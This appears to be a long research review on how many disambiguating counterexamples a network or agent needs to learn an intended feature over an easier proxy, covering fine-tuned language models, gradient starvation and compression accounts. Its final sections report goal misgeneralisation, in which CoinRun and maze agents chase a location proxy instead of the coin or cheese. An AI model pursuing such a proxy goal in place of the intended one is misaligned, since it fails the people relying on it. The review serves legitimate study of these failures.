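| Sequence has | Right label | Rule: a 2 is present | Rule: both are present | Rule: at least one is present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both features | 1 | right | right | right |
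| Neither feature | 0 | right | right | right |
| Only the 2 | 0 | wrong | right | wrong |
| Only the intended feature | 1 | wrong | wrong | right |

The rule that requires both features gets a perfect training score if all the counterexamples are proxy-only, and the rule that accepts either feature gets one if they are all intended-only. Both kinds of counterexample are needed to make the intended rule the only one of these four with a perfect score.

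Jha and colleagues trained 1,191 classifiers, with between 0 and 100,000 proxy-only sequences and between 0 and 100,000 intended-only sequences in the training data. In a regression that controlled for the size and balance of the data, adding proxy-only sequences improved accuracy on proxy-only test sequences (a coefficient of 0.37) and had no detectable effect on intended-only ones (0.03). Adding intended-only sequences improved accuracy on intended-only test sequences (0.46) and slightly reduced it on proxy-only ones (−0.14). When the intended feature was one of the two hardest, large numbers of proxy-only sequences eventually produced perfect accuracy on every group except the intended-only one, as would happen if the classifier required both features.

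Designers usually have far more of one kind of counter-evidence than the other. In natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, a well-known proxy is that the two sentences share most of their words. A program can easily write examples that have only the proxy, such as "man bites dog" paired with "dog bites man". Pairs where one sentence follows from the other without sharing its words probably need a human author.

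### From one in ten thousand to an even balance

To see which features a trained classifier used, Jha and colleagues calculated the mutual information between each feature and the classifier's answers. Mutual information is 1 bit when a feature completely determines the answer and 0 when the two are unrelated. They plotted it against the ratio of ambiguous sequences (those with both features) to proxy-only ones.

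When the intended feature was "contains a 1", the classifier used the 1 and ignored the proxy, a 2, even with only one proxy-only sequence for every 10,000 ambiguous ones. With 100,000 ambiguous sequences, that is ten proxy-only sequences, or 0.005% of the training set. When the intended feature was neighbouring duplicates, the classifier stopped responding to the 2 once proxy-only sequences were as common as ambiguous ones, but it still made little use of the duplicates. At that ratio, proxy-only sequences made up as much as a third of the data.

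These curves average over runs with different numbers of intended-only sequences, so in many of the runs at 10,000 to 1 the classifier also had intended-only sequences to learn from. Lovering and colleagues avoided this by training a very similar LSTM with proxy-only sequences as the only counterexamples. When the intended feature was "contains a 1", the error fell to zero at an α of 0.1%, which is 200 sequences in 200,000. The classifier made no errors even on intended-only test sequences, which it had never seen in training. A rule requiring both a 1 and a 2 would have fitted the training data equally well, but the network learned the simpler rule. With the three harder features, the classifiers eventually did well on sequences with both features but never on intended-only ones.

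For neighbouring duplicates, when the training set had 0 or 10 intended-only sequences, no number of proxy-only sequences changed the error on intended-only tests, and the same was true with the two kinds of sequence swapped. A single α\* is therefore a simplification, because the mix of counterexamples matters as well as their total share.

### Why a small dose can backfire

Adding a few counterexamples often lowered accuracy before raising it. As Jha and colleagues added intended-only sequences, up to about 2,000 (1% of the training data), accuracy rose on sequences containing the intended feature, with or without the proxy. It stayed flat or fell on sequences that lacked the intended feature.

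A classifier that looks only for a 2 cannot distinguish sequences with neither feature from sequences with only the intended feature, because neither group contains a 2. It can improve on intended-only sequences only by answering 1 more often whenever there is no 2, and then it makes more mistakes on sequences with neither feature. In the experiments, the gap in how often the classifier answered 1 on these two groups stayed flat during this phase, so the intended feature was probably contributing nothing new. With larger doses, the gap widened and accuracy rose on all four groups.

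Jha and colleagues interpret the early phase as a move from one superficial rule ("no 2 means 0") to another ("no 2 means 1"). A complete switch can't be the whole explanation, since the classifier would correct at most 2,000 training sequences and misclassify 100,000 that it had right. They also suggest, but did not test, that when neighbouring duplicates are the intended feature and intended-only examples make up about 1% of the data, the classifier may learn something like particular pairs of numbers. For example, it could memorise that "11 11" goes with the label 1, which would not help on test sequences made from different numbers. At about this percentage, adding proxy-only sequences sometimes made the results worse.

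A designer who adds a few counterexamples and then tests only on similar cases will see an improvement, but may not notice that errors have increased on other cases. Overall accuracy can also hide the change, since gains in one group offset losses in another. Jha and colleagues used a single initial training size, so they couldn't tell whether this problem depends on the proportion of counterexamples (about 1% of the data) or their number (about 2,000).

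### Twenty pairs of grammatical features

Lovering and colleagues tested whether description length could predict α\* for pretrained language models. They *fine-tuned* the models (continued training them on a small dataset for a particular task) to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Four of the models, BERT, RoBERTa, T5 and GPT-2, had already learned from large collections of text. The fifth was an LSTM that started with GloVe word vectors, which give each word the same list of numbers in every context.

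Each of the 20 datasets pairs an intended grammatical rule with a proxy, using sentences built from simple templates. The rules concern agreement between subject and verb, the placement of words such as "ever", and gaps like the missing object at the end of "I know what you recognized". The proxies include sentence length, verb tense and the presence of particular words. One rule allows "No student who was wrong ever resigned" but not "The student who was not wrong ever resigned". Both sentences contain a negative word, so a model that accepts any sentence with "no" or "not" gets the second one wrong.

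Each dataset began with 2,000 sentences, half with both the rule and the proxy and half with neither. Lovering and colleagues then added proxy-only sentences at seven rates: 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. They trained each model with three seeds at each rate. The proxy-only rate is the α of the training set, and they defined the *minimum sufficient rate* as the lowest rate at which the model's F-score on test data exceeds 0.99. The F-score combines the share of accepted sentences that are grammatical with the share of grammatical sentences that the model accepts. The minimum sufficient rate is a coarse measurement of α\*. A rule-proxy pair that needs 21% and one that needs 49% both get a minimum sufficient rate of 50%, and at 0.1% the training set contains only about two counterexamples.

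To measure the proxy's description length, each model was trained to tell proxy-only sentences from sentences with neither feature. For the intended feature, it was trained to tell sentences with both features from proxy-only sentences. A more direct test would have used intended-only sentences, but these are hard to write. For example, "ever" needs a licensing word such as "no", so a correct sentence with "ever" and no such word may not exist. Both methods were possible with the number sequences, and they gave the same order of difficulty.

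Relative salience is the proxy's description length divided by the intended feature's, and it varied widely. In one dataset for subject-verb agreement, the proxy was that the verb agreed with the nearest noun, whether or not that noun was its subject. For BERT, this proxy's description length was 305 bits and the true rule's was 113, a relative salience of 2.7. When the proxy was that grammatical sentences begin with certain words, its description length was only 12 bits and the rule's was 150, a relative salience of 0.08. The ratio also depends on the model. For GPT-2, the nearest-noun proxy's description length was 348 bits and the rule's was 463, so the proxy was easier to detect.

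### How well relative salience predicts α\*

Lovering and colleagues compared relative salience with the threshold using Spearman's rank correlation, which is −1 when ranking the pairs by relative salience exactly reverses their ranking by threshold, and 0 when the two rankings are unrelated. An earlier version of the paper gives −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5. The final version leaves out pairs in which a model could not reach 90% accuracy on both features separately, and its correlations are somewhat weaker. The last two columns show how well the description length of each feature alone predicts the threshold.

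| Model | Relative salience, earlier version | Relative salience, final version | Intended feature alone, final version | Proxy alone, final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | −0.79 | 0.68 | −0.63 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | −0.71 | 0.04 | −0.69 |
| T5 | −0.67 | −0.55 | 0.81 | −0.03 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.29 | −0.11 | −0.24 |
| GloVe LSTM | −0.58 | −0.48 | 0.29 | −0.38 |

For every model, the number of counterexamples needed correlates negatively with relative salience, so models needed fewer when the intended feature was easier to detect compared with the proxy. Relative salience usually predicted this threshold better than either feature alone, except for T5 in the final version, where the intended feature alone did better. The final correlations for GPT-2 and the GloVe model are not statistically significant.

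GPT-2's weak result may come partly from the measure, because with only seven possible thresholds and at most 20 pairs, many pairs must tie. The final version mainly reports a different outcome, the average F-score over all rates and test sentence types, which uses every run. Relative salience correlated with this score at 0.79 for BERT, 0.83 for RoBERTa, 0.57 for T5 and 0.73 for GPT-2, all significant. The correlation was only 0.14 for the GloVe model, because it learned just 11 of the 20 tasks and needed a rate of 50% for most of those. At that rate, the proxy rule gives the right answer only half the time.

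When the intended feature was much easier to detect than the proxy, BERT and T5 learned the right rule even though the two features always occurred together in training. These pairs needed no counterexamples, so α\* is effectively zero. When the proxy was much easier to detect, a model could learn either feature separately but, given both, would keep using the proxy until the evidence against it was strong.

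The natural-language tests, however, included no sentences with only the intended feature. They covered sentences with both features, neither feature, or only the proxy, so a model that accepted a sentence only when it had both features would get a perfect F-score. A model that passes has therefore stopped relying on the proxy alone, but it may still require the proxy alongside the intended feature. This was the kind of error that persisted in the number-sequence experiments, which did include intended-only tests.

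The study is also correlational. Lovering and colleagues did not test whether making a feature easier to detect lowers its threshold, and they note that the link between extractability and use may not be causal. They suggest first training the model on a related task, which might make a grammatical feature easier to extract. Each dataset had only one deliberate proxy, whereas ordinary text has many. The sentences came from small grammars, and the models are tiny by 2026 standards.

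### More recent tests

*Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026) tested an artificial shortcut on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. As the shortcut's correlation with the label rose from 0.5 to 0.8, 0.95 and 1.0, accuracy on clean images fell from 78.2% to 74.8%, 58.5% and 10.2%, the last of which is about what guessing would achieve. Most of the drop came between 0.8 and 1.0, so the first few counterexamples had a large effect. The experiment used only one shortcut, so it can't show whether a fainter one would have needed fewer counterexamples.

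The choice of optimizer may also shift α\*. Vasudeva and colleagues paired a simple proxy with a more complex intended feature that always matched the label, and found that networks trained with stochastic gradient descent relied on the proxy more than networks trained with Adam.

*From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) gives a theoretical parallel to the pairs that needed no counterexamples. It analyses a simplified *transformer*, the type of network behind BERT and GPT-2, trained on sequences where a shortcut based on position always gives the right answer. It proves that the network still learns the more general rule, which looks up what followed an earlier occurrence of the same item, if the training sequences are diverse enough. The required diversity rises with the number of different items that can trigger the lookup. So variety in ambiguous data can sometimes replace disambiguating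 examples, at least in this network.

Another result, from *When Data Imbalance Helps* (Chou and Hoang, 2026), suggests that harder rules do not always need more counterexamples. Chou and Hoang trained small transformers on sequences of five integers. The intended rule was whether the sum was odd or even, which requires all five numbers, and the proxy was whether the largest number was odd or even. They varied α, the share of training examples on which the two disagreed, and trained each network with 30 seeds. The proxy gives the wrong answer on all 2,048 test examples, and they counted a run as successful if it ever got every one right.

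| Network | α = 10% | α = 30% | α = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one attention head | 0% | 7% | 33% |
| Two layers, two attention heads | 77% | 43% | 0% |

As the earlier studies would suggest, the smaller network succeeded more often with more counterexamples, but the larger one succeeded less often. Even at α = 50%, where the proxy carries no information about the answer, none of its 30 runs learned the intended rule. Using the first number as the proxy gave a similar pattern, with success rates of 77%, 67% and 0%.

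Chou and Hoang suggest that a strong proxy helps the larger network get started. The network quickly learns the proxy, so its errors on the ambiguous majority almost vanish and those examples stop influencing training. The remaining errors are on the counterexamples, whose gradient, the signal that changes the weights, was about 9 to 17 times as large at α = 10%. In a network with enough capacity, this may push the weights towards the intended rule. The evidence for this is correlational, because they did not intervene on the mechanism. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, made success less stable. At α = 10%, 21 of the 30 larger networks still reached a perfect score, but 15 of them later returned to near-proxy behaviour.

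Parity is an extreme case, and none of the other studies found a network that learned at 10% and failed at 50%. But the parity result means that α\* may not be a threshold above which a network always learns the intended goal. It would be risky to assume that because one fraction works in an experiment, a larger one will work too.

Making a rule longer also doesn't always reduce a network's preference for it in proportion. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) reports training language models on arithmetic that mixed correct answers with answers produced by a false rule. The false rule added a number from a fixed table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 numbers to the first product in a problem and left the rest of the working correct. If the models' preference for correct answers were proportional to the length of the false rule, it should have grown with the table. The measured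 preference did rise, but the paper attributes this to a flaw in the scoring. A model that hasn't learned the table spreads its probability over many wrong answers, which makes the correct one look preferred. The experiment varied the length of a rule, not how easily a network detects a feature, so it doesn't contradict Lovering and colleagues. It does show that description length can appear to predict a network's preferences for reasons unrelated to simplicity.

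## Why would a difference in ease turn into a difference in data?

Lovering and colleagues found that language models usually needed more counterexamples when the intended feature was harder to detect than the proxy, but their correlations don't show why. The reason affects whether a designer should plan for a certain number of disambiguating examples or a certain share of the training data. One explanation treats training as data compression, another depends on the order in which a network learns its features, and a third depends on how close training gets to the best possible policy.

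### Paying for a longer rule

Marty and colleagues model a trained network as the cheapest way to send N labels to someone who already has the inputs. The sender first transmits a rule, which takes L bits, and then uses the rule to encode the labels, which takes c bits each on average. The total is

L + N · c

The proxy rule has a small L, but it is sometimes wrong, so it leaves more bits to send per label. The intended rule is longer and leaves fewer. With little data the length of the rule dominates the total and the proxy is cheaper. The intended rule becomes cheaper when

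N · (c_proxy − c_intended) > L_intended − L_proxy

Here is an invented example. Suppose the intended rule is never wrong and the proxy is wrong exactly on the disambiguating examples, a share α of the data. The best a sender can do with the proxy is to trust it with probability 1 − α. Each label then costs −log₂(1 − α) bits when the proxy is right and −log₂ α bits when it is wrong, which averages out at the binary entropy

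H(α) = −α log₂ α − (1 − α) log₂(1 − α)

The intended rule costs nothing per label, so it wins once N · H(α) exceeds the gap in length. This is what happens if the gap is 500 bits:

| α | Bits wasted per example, H(α) | Examples needed | Disambiguating examples among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.469 | 1,070 | 107 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 6,200 | 62 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 43,800 | 44 |

Between the last two rows, the dataset has to grow sevenfold, but the number of disambiguating examples falls from 62 to 44. A counterexample is more surprising when the proxy is nearly always right, so it takes more bits to encode. At α = 1%, the sender uses about 8.1 bits for each one, including the small amount needed to encode the 99 ambiguous examples that come with it. At 0.1%, the sender uses about 11.4. If the gap were 5,000 bits, every row would need ten times as many examples.

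The compression account therefore predicts a number of disambiguating examples, roughly proportional to the gap in length, more than a fixed fraction of the dataset. The threshold fraction, α\*, depends on the size of the dataset. With a gap of 500 bits, α\* is 11% for 1,000 examples, 0.56% for 10,000 and 0.04% for 100,000.

The account also relies on a difference between description lengths, whereas Lovering and colleagues used a ratio. A 10-bit proxy and a 20-bit intended rule have the same relative salience as a 10,000-bit proxy and a 20,000-bit intended rule, but on this account the second pair needs a thousand times as much data. Once a proxy is easy, making it easier should have little effect. If the intended rule takes 500 bits, shortening the proxy from 100 bits to 10 raises the gap from 400 to 490, while lengthening the intended rule tenfold instead raises it to 4,900.

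### Do networks switch rules where compression predicts?

Marty and colleagues tested the crossover on their coloured digits. In one setup, the digit's shape always gave the right answer and its colour gave it 75% of the time. They measured each rule's length by applying the prequential code to data with every other feature shuffled. They combined this length with the number of bits needed to encode each label using the rule to predict the dataset size at which shape should overtake colour. Then they trained ordinary networks on datasets of increasing size and noted the size at which shuffling the digits began to hurt accuracy more than shuffling the colours.

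The predicted and observed sizes correlated at 0.976 across all configurations tested. When colour was less reliable, the networks switched to shape with less data, as the formula implies.

The prediction is not fully independent of the network, because the description lengths come from how quickly a network of the same kind learns each feature alone. The experiment therefore shows that these separate learning curves predict which feature a network relies on more when both are present. The networks were small, with two hidden layers, and the images were 32 pixels wide. The theory also assumes that the learner uses one feature or the other, but the real networks shifted gradually and used some of both around the crossover.

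More data can also move a network away from the intended feature when a third rule is longer than the intended one but more accurate on the training data. In another setup, Marty and colleagues flipped 15% of the labels, so shape was right only 85% of the time, and they made colour useless on its own. A watermark on each picture showed which of two colour codes applied, so a network that memorised all 100 watermark patterns could predict every label, including the flipped ones. As predicted, the networks relied on shape at intermediate dataset sizes and on the watermark at large ones.

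There is therefore a minimum amount of data for learning the intended rule and, when the labels are noisy, possibly a maximum. In this example, the shape rule uses H(0.15), or about 0.61, extra bits to encode each label. The maximum number of labels is the extra length of the watermark rule, in bits, divided by 0.61.

### A learned proxy leaves little error to learn from

The compression account compares finished rules and ignores how a network learns them. Networks learn in small steps, and what they learn early changes the size of the later steps.

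With two classes, the usual cross-entropy loss depends on each example's *margin*, m, which is positive when the network's answer is right and grows with its confidence. The example pushes on the weights with a strength of

1 / (1 + eᵐ)

An untrained network has a margin of about 0, so every example pushes with a strength of 0.5. If the network then learns the proxy well enough to reach a margin of 5, and the training data has no counterexamples, the push falls to about 0.007. The intended feature is as informative as before, but it now receives about a 75th of the original signal.

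Suppose instead that 1% of the examples are counterexamples. The proxy gives them a margin of −5, so each pushes with a strength of 0.993, and the average push over the whole dataset is about 0.017. The counterexamples supply 60% of that average, which is still only a 30th of what it was at the start.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name *gradient starvation* for this effect, in a model where frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) calculates how strong the effect is when a fraction α of the training examples are counterexamples. A network that uses only the proxy does best with a margin of ln((1 − α)/α), which is 4.6 at α = 1%. At that margin, the signal for the intended feature is 4α(1 − α) times what it would be if the proxy and the label were unrelated, or 36% at α = 10%, 4% at α = 1%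 and 0.4% at α = 0.1%.

For small α, halving the share of counterexamples halves the signal, so the network takes roughly twice as many steps to learn the intended feature. It therefore trains on about the same number of counterexamples.

### Why the easier feature does the starving

When two features both predict the label, the easier one to learn contributes more to the model's margin. Suppose a linear model has two features that agree on every training example, and the proxy is ten times larger in the input. Under gradient descent, each feature's contribution to the margin grows in proportion to the square of its size, because size affects both how fast its weight grows and how much that weight counts. When the margin reaches 5, the proxy contributes 4.95 and the intended feature 0.05. On the first counterexample, where the features disagree, the margin is −4.9, so the model is confidently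 wrong. If the features had been the same size, each would have contributed 2.5, and the model would have been undecided.

After that, the intended feature grows at a rate set by its size and α. Halving its size cuts the rate to a quarter. Making the proxy even larger only makes the slowdown start slightly earlier. In this simple model, as in the compression account, an easy proxy does harm mostly because it is easier than the intended feature, and making it easier still adds little.

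*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) formally defines one feature as starving another if making the first stronger lowers the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that, for a very wide network and two classes, this happens when two features of unequal strength overlap slightly in the training examples.

Their simplest demonstration uses two crescents of points, one for each class. When the crescents overlapped slightly from left to right, so that no straight line could separate them, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both the horizontal and the vertical position. They then moved the crescents just far enough apart for a straight line to fit between them, and the network used only the horizontal position. Longer training, weight decay and a switch to the Adam optimizer didn't restore the curved boundary.

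They also tried a remedy called spectral decoupling, which penalises large outputs instead of large weights. This discourages the network from building a large margin on any feature. They tested it on coloured digits whose colour matched the label for 90% of the images in one training set and 80% in another, but for only 10% of the test images. An ordinary network got 23.7% of the test images right, one trained with spectral decoupling got 68.4%, and one trained on grey images got 73.0%.

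A second test was to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training photographs. The penalty raised accuracy on the worst-classified group from 40% to 83%.

The training data was the same with and without the penalty, so the data alone cannot determine which feature a network uses. This is compatible with Marty and colleagues' account, since their description lengths depend on the learning algorithm, but they would have to measure the lengths again whenever the training changed. The size of the improvement is less certain, because Pezeshki and colleagues tuned the penalty for the digits using the test data, and for the photographs they used a variant with four settings to tune.

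### How the slowdown looks in practice

Qiu and colleagues trained networks on strings of +1s and −1s. The intended feature was the product of several chosen entries, and the proxy was a product of fewer entries, which is easier to learn. The simpler the proxy, the longer the networks took to learn the intended feature. Training time changed little with the proxy's reliability up to a point, then rose steeply. Even at α = 1%, networks that received fresh examples at every step eventually learned the intended feature perfectly. On datasets of limited size, slower learning led to worse final results.

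They also built a task in which networks learned both features gradually and at the same time, with no clear stage at which the networks had learned only the proxy. Starvation is a clearer explanation when the proxy is much easier to learn than the intended feature.

*On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (Chiang, 2021) varied both the rarity of counterexamples and the difficulty of the intended feature. The proxy was a marker with two possible values. The intended feature was a position in a list, and odd and even positions had different labels. A longer list makes the feature harder to learn because each position appears less often. The table shows how many training steps a linear model needed to become perfectly accurate, averaged over 25 runs.

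| Length of list | α = 4% | α = 10% | α = 25% | α = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3,680 | 2,664 | 1,420 | 306 |
| 100 | 5,466 | 3,789 | 1,952 | 330 |
| 500 | 11,127 | 7,912 | 4,321 | 576 |

At α = 50%, where the proxy carries no information about the label, training with a list of 500 took about twice as long as with a list of 50. At α = 4% it took three times as long, so difficulty slowed training more when counterexamples were rarer. The first two columns also bear on whether to measure counterexamples as a count or a share. Counterexamples are two and a half times rarer at 4% than at 10%, but training took only 1.4 times as long, so the model at 4% needed to see only a little over half as many. The effect was much weaker in deeper networks. With three layers and a list of 50, training took 302 steps at 4% and 106 at 50%.

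A network can learn the proxy first even without cross-entropy. *Bias in Motion* (Jain, Nobahari and colleagues, 2024) works out mathematically how a linear classifier learns when it is trained on squared error and sees each example once. In one case, where the proxy was right 90% of the time, the classifier lined up with the proxy first and the true rule later. The rule takes (v + Δ)/Δ times as long to learn as the proxy, where v measures how far apart the proxy places the two clusters of data and Δ is the variance within each cluster. In their example v was 16 and Δ was 0.1, so the classifier learned the proxy about 160 times faster. With 1,000 input features and their learning rate, that means about 120 examples for the proxy and 20,000 for the rule.

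*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) uses the kernel theory of very wide networks to prove that proxies that are both strong and common get a similar early lead.

All these calculations assume that the network keeps getting counterexamples wrong until it learns the intended feature. With a fixed dataset, it may memorise them instead, as Puli and colleagues' linear model did with its 100 counterexamples. A memorised counterexample also has a large margin, so it no longer does much to make the network learn the intended feature. The number of distinct counterexamples therefore matters in itself, because ten are easier to memorise than ten thousand.

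### What near-optimal training permits

The third explanation comes from Theorem 1 of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, which applies to agents trained on reward. If training can stop at any policy within ε of the best, it can stop at one that pursues the proxy whenever α is no larger than ε.

The theorem contains no salience term, but many policies lie within ε of the best, and salience could influence which of them a network learns. Salience could also increase ε, because a network that has learned an easy proxy improves so slowly on the remaining cases that training ends further from the best policy.

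Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, provide a formula that can fill this gap. They study an idealised learner that holds a probability distribution over policies and updates it after each episode. Two quantities determine which policy it favours. The policy's *regret* is how far its expected reward falls short of the best possible. Its *local learning coefficient* measures complexity, and is low when a large region of nearby network weights performs about as well. After N episodes, the learner favours a simple policy over a better and more complex one as long as

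difference in regret < difference in complexity · ln N / N

The right-hand side plays the same role as ε, and it grows with the difference in complexity. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that this difference is 200 and the learner has seen a million episodes, which makes the right-hand side 0.0028. If a corner-seeking mouse loses the whole reward in every distinguishing maze, α\* is about 0.28%, or 2,800 mazes. A difference ten times as large raises α\* to 2.8%. If the difference stays at 200 but the learner sees ten million episodes, α\* falls to about 0.032%, or 3,200 mazes. So for an agent, too, the number of distinguishing levels needed stays nearly constant as the number of episodes grows, while their share falls.

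This argument has two gaps. Elliott and colleagues say that nobody has worked out how their idealised learner relates to ordinary training. The complexity of a policy is also not the same as the salience of a feature. A paler piece of cheese might make a cheese-seeking policy more complex in their sense, but they did not test this.

### A mouse that heads for the corner and then stops

Elliott and colleagues tested whether agents move from simple policies to complex ones. They trained a mouse in an 11 × 11 grid with no inner walls. In one set of runs, the cheese was in a random square in 60% of the levels and in the top-left corner in the rest. At first the mouse wandered up and left at random. Later it headed straight for the corner, collecting the cheese if it was on the way, and finally it learned to go to the cheese wherever it was. Across 25 networks, the complexity estimate averaged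 28 in the first stage, 126 in the second and 329 in the third, while regret fell at each change.

Stopping one of these runs after 2,000 training steps would have produced a corner-seeking mouse, even though the cheese was in a random place most of the time. A threshold fraction measured at the end of training therefore depends on how long training lasts.

The size of the difference in regret also mattered, though not always in the expected direction. With a discount factor close to 1, a slow route reduces the mouse's return only a little, so the mouse has less to gain from walking straight to the corner. In a formula fitted to the runs, raising the discount factor from 0.97 to 0.99 delayed the second stage by about 1,000 steps. Raising the share of random cheese placement from 40% to 70% delayed it by about 200 steps, although the researchers had also expected more random placement to make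 the mouse leave the first stage more readily.

Rare levels have little influence in Theorem 1 because the training objective is an average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also analyse an objective called *minimax expected regret*, in which an adversary chooses the levels where the policy has the most regret. They prove that a policy within ε of the best on this objective is also within ε of the best in deployment, for any α. In practice the adversary must find distinguishing levels before it can choose them, so the methods they tested also usually failed when α was small enough.

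### A number of examples, or a share of them?

Most of the experiments so far cannot show whether the number or the share of disambiguating examples matters. Jha and colleagues used a single initial training size, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained the agents in each game for a fixed number of steps on newly generated mazes, so in both studies a larger share also meant a larger number. The clearest evidence that the number matters comes from the coloured digits. Marty and colleagues found that networks abandoned the proxy as the dataset grew, even though the proxy's reliability stayed the same.

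The order of the examples also matters, and comparing finished rules cannot explain this. Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, asked 207 people to sort drawings of bugs into good and bad. One feature, such as the wings, gave the right answer for 75% of the 240 bugs each person saw, and the rest were exceptions. The exceptions became more common over time for some people, became rarer for others, and were evenly spread for the rest. The researchers also trained one small network on each person's exact sequence.

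| Exceptions during training | People who learned the exceptions | Networks that learned the exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Increasingly common | 65% | 51% |
| Evenly spread | 44% | 41% |
| Increasingly rare | 19% | 29% |

Marty and colleagues' formula gives the same result for all three orders because N and α are the same. A learner that relies mostly on recent examples would produce these differences, since half of the first group's final trials were exceptions. However, with only eight different bugs, a learner could memorise the exceptions. The researchers also chose the networks' learning rate and internal noise to match the human results, although making exceptions more common over time helped the networks in 34 of the 35 combinations they tried.

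All three explanations predict the opposite of one result from the previous section, in which Chou and Hoang's larger parity networks succeeded less often when counterexamples were more common.

Several experiments could test whether the number of counterexamples matters or their share of the data. One is to dilute them. Suppose 62 counterexamples in 6,200 examples are just enough, and someone adds 55,800 ambiguous examples, so that the share of counterexamples, α, falls from 1% to 0.1%. Encoding the proxy's errors would then take 707 bits. If the proxy's description is only 500 bits shorter than the intended rule's, the compression account predicts that the network will still learn the intended rule. If training instead tolerates a fixed error rate ε between 0.1% and 1%, the network may go back to learning the proxy. The starvation account predicts that the signal for the intended feature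 falls to about a tenth of its earlier strength, so the outcome depends on whether training also lasts longer.

Another test is to copy each counterexample ten times. This raises the counterexamples' share of the data without adding information, because a compressor can reconstruct the other nine copies from one. If the tolerance is fixed, the copies would help as much as new examples. Starvation predicts that they will help only until the network memorises them.

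A third test is to train for longer on the same data. The compression explanation predicts no change, while the starvation explanation predicts improvement, again unless the network memorises the counterexamples.

For the mouse, one would compare a run at α = 1% with a run ten times as long at α = 0.1%, using new mazes throughout. Both runs contain the same number of distinguishing mazes. If the mouse learns to find the cheese only in the first run, the share of distinguishing mazes matters. If it learns equally well in both, either the number matters or longer training has reduced ε in proportion, and both explanations have the same implication for how much data to collect.

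## How much data separates a place from an object?

In two games that Langosco and colleagues modified, the proxy is a place and the intended goal is an object. In CoinRun, the place is the right-hand end of the level and the object is a coin. In their version of the maze game, the place is the upper right corner and the object is the cheese. They also varied how closely the object was tied to the place during training, so the results are evidence about α\* for agents.

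### A coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun to test whether agents can play levels they have never seen. The character starts at the far left and has to get past fixed and moving obstacles to a single coin at the far right. Only the coin gives a reward, and the level ends when the character touches it or dies, or after 1,000 time steps. An agent that learns to go right can therefore earn the same reward as one that learns to get the coin.

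Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million time steps, then put the coin in a random reachable spot. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. Agents trained from different seeds did the same. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network with memory, and saw the same behaviour. An agent that misses the coin stays at the end of the level until time runs out and gets no reward.

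### Collecting coins by accident

An agent that runs to the right and ignores coins will still bump into some of them, so the share of coins an agent collects doesn't by itself show whether it was heading for them. As a baseline, Langosco and colleagues therefore calculated how often an agent would have touched the coin if the coin had been invisible.

A policy can collect many coins without seeking them. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) wrote a script that ignores the screen and picks at random between moving right, up-right and down-right. It collected 55.50% of the randomly placed coins. An agent trained with the coin always at the end collected 59.13%, which could be mistaken for moderate success at seeking coins without the script for comparison. Armstrong and colleagues think the agent's extra 3.63 points may come just from avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

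In Shah and colleagues' experiment, agents trained the ordinary way earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible. Langosco and colleagues' agents, however, missed the coin less often than the invisible-coin baseline predicts, even when the coin had always been at the end in training. The coin may have attracted those agents a little, or the baseline may have been slightly off. The two groups computed the baseline differently, so their numbers aren't comparable.

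### What 2% of levels amounts to

Langosco and colleagues then trained a series of agents with the coin randomly placed in some share of the training levels. They counted how often each agent missed the coin and went on to the end of the level. With random coins in only 2% of levels, the smallest nonzero share they report, agents did so much less often, and larger shares reduced the rate further.

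This result doesn't determine α\*. If the agent only has to go for the coin most of the time, 2% may be more than enough, and 0.2% might have worked. If it must do so reliably, the threshold may be above 2%.

The share of disambiguating levels was also smaller than 2%. A randomly placed coin only penalizes running right if the runner misses it, and the script missed 44.5% of coins. That puts α at about 0.9%, and probably a bit lower, because some of the script's misses were deaths that a competent runner would have avoided. Out of 100,000 levels, 2,000 would have had a random coin, and fewer than 900 of those would have penalized the proxy. Every run used the same number of levels, so we can't tell from this result whether the share or the number of disambiguating levels mattered.

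Shah and colleagues also varied how far from the end of the level the coin could appear, in steps of a tenth of the level's length. Agents trained with the coin in the last 20% had seen it in only three horizontal positions, at 80%, 90% and 100% of the way along, but at test time they collected coins anywhere in the level. The results are averages over ten seeds, with 1,000 test episodes per seed.

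Unrewarded levels and a little human feedback can also supply the missing information. Armstrong and colleagues gave their algorithm images from 50 random-coin levels, with no rewards. The algorithm produced two candidate goals, the end of the level and the coin, and one bit of human feedback was enough to choose between them. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent collected 71.70% of the coins. The result is hard to assess because the algorithm is proprietary, but it illustrates that α\* assumes a particular way of learning from the examples.

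### A corner that grows into a region

The maze agent was harder to correct. When the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, the mouse went to that corner at test time even when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese placed randomly within a square region in that corner, varying the region's size from 1 to 16. Agents trained on larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. The researchers were somewhat surprised that the agents still went to the corner when the cheese had not always been there in training.

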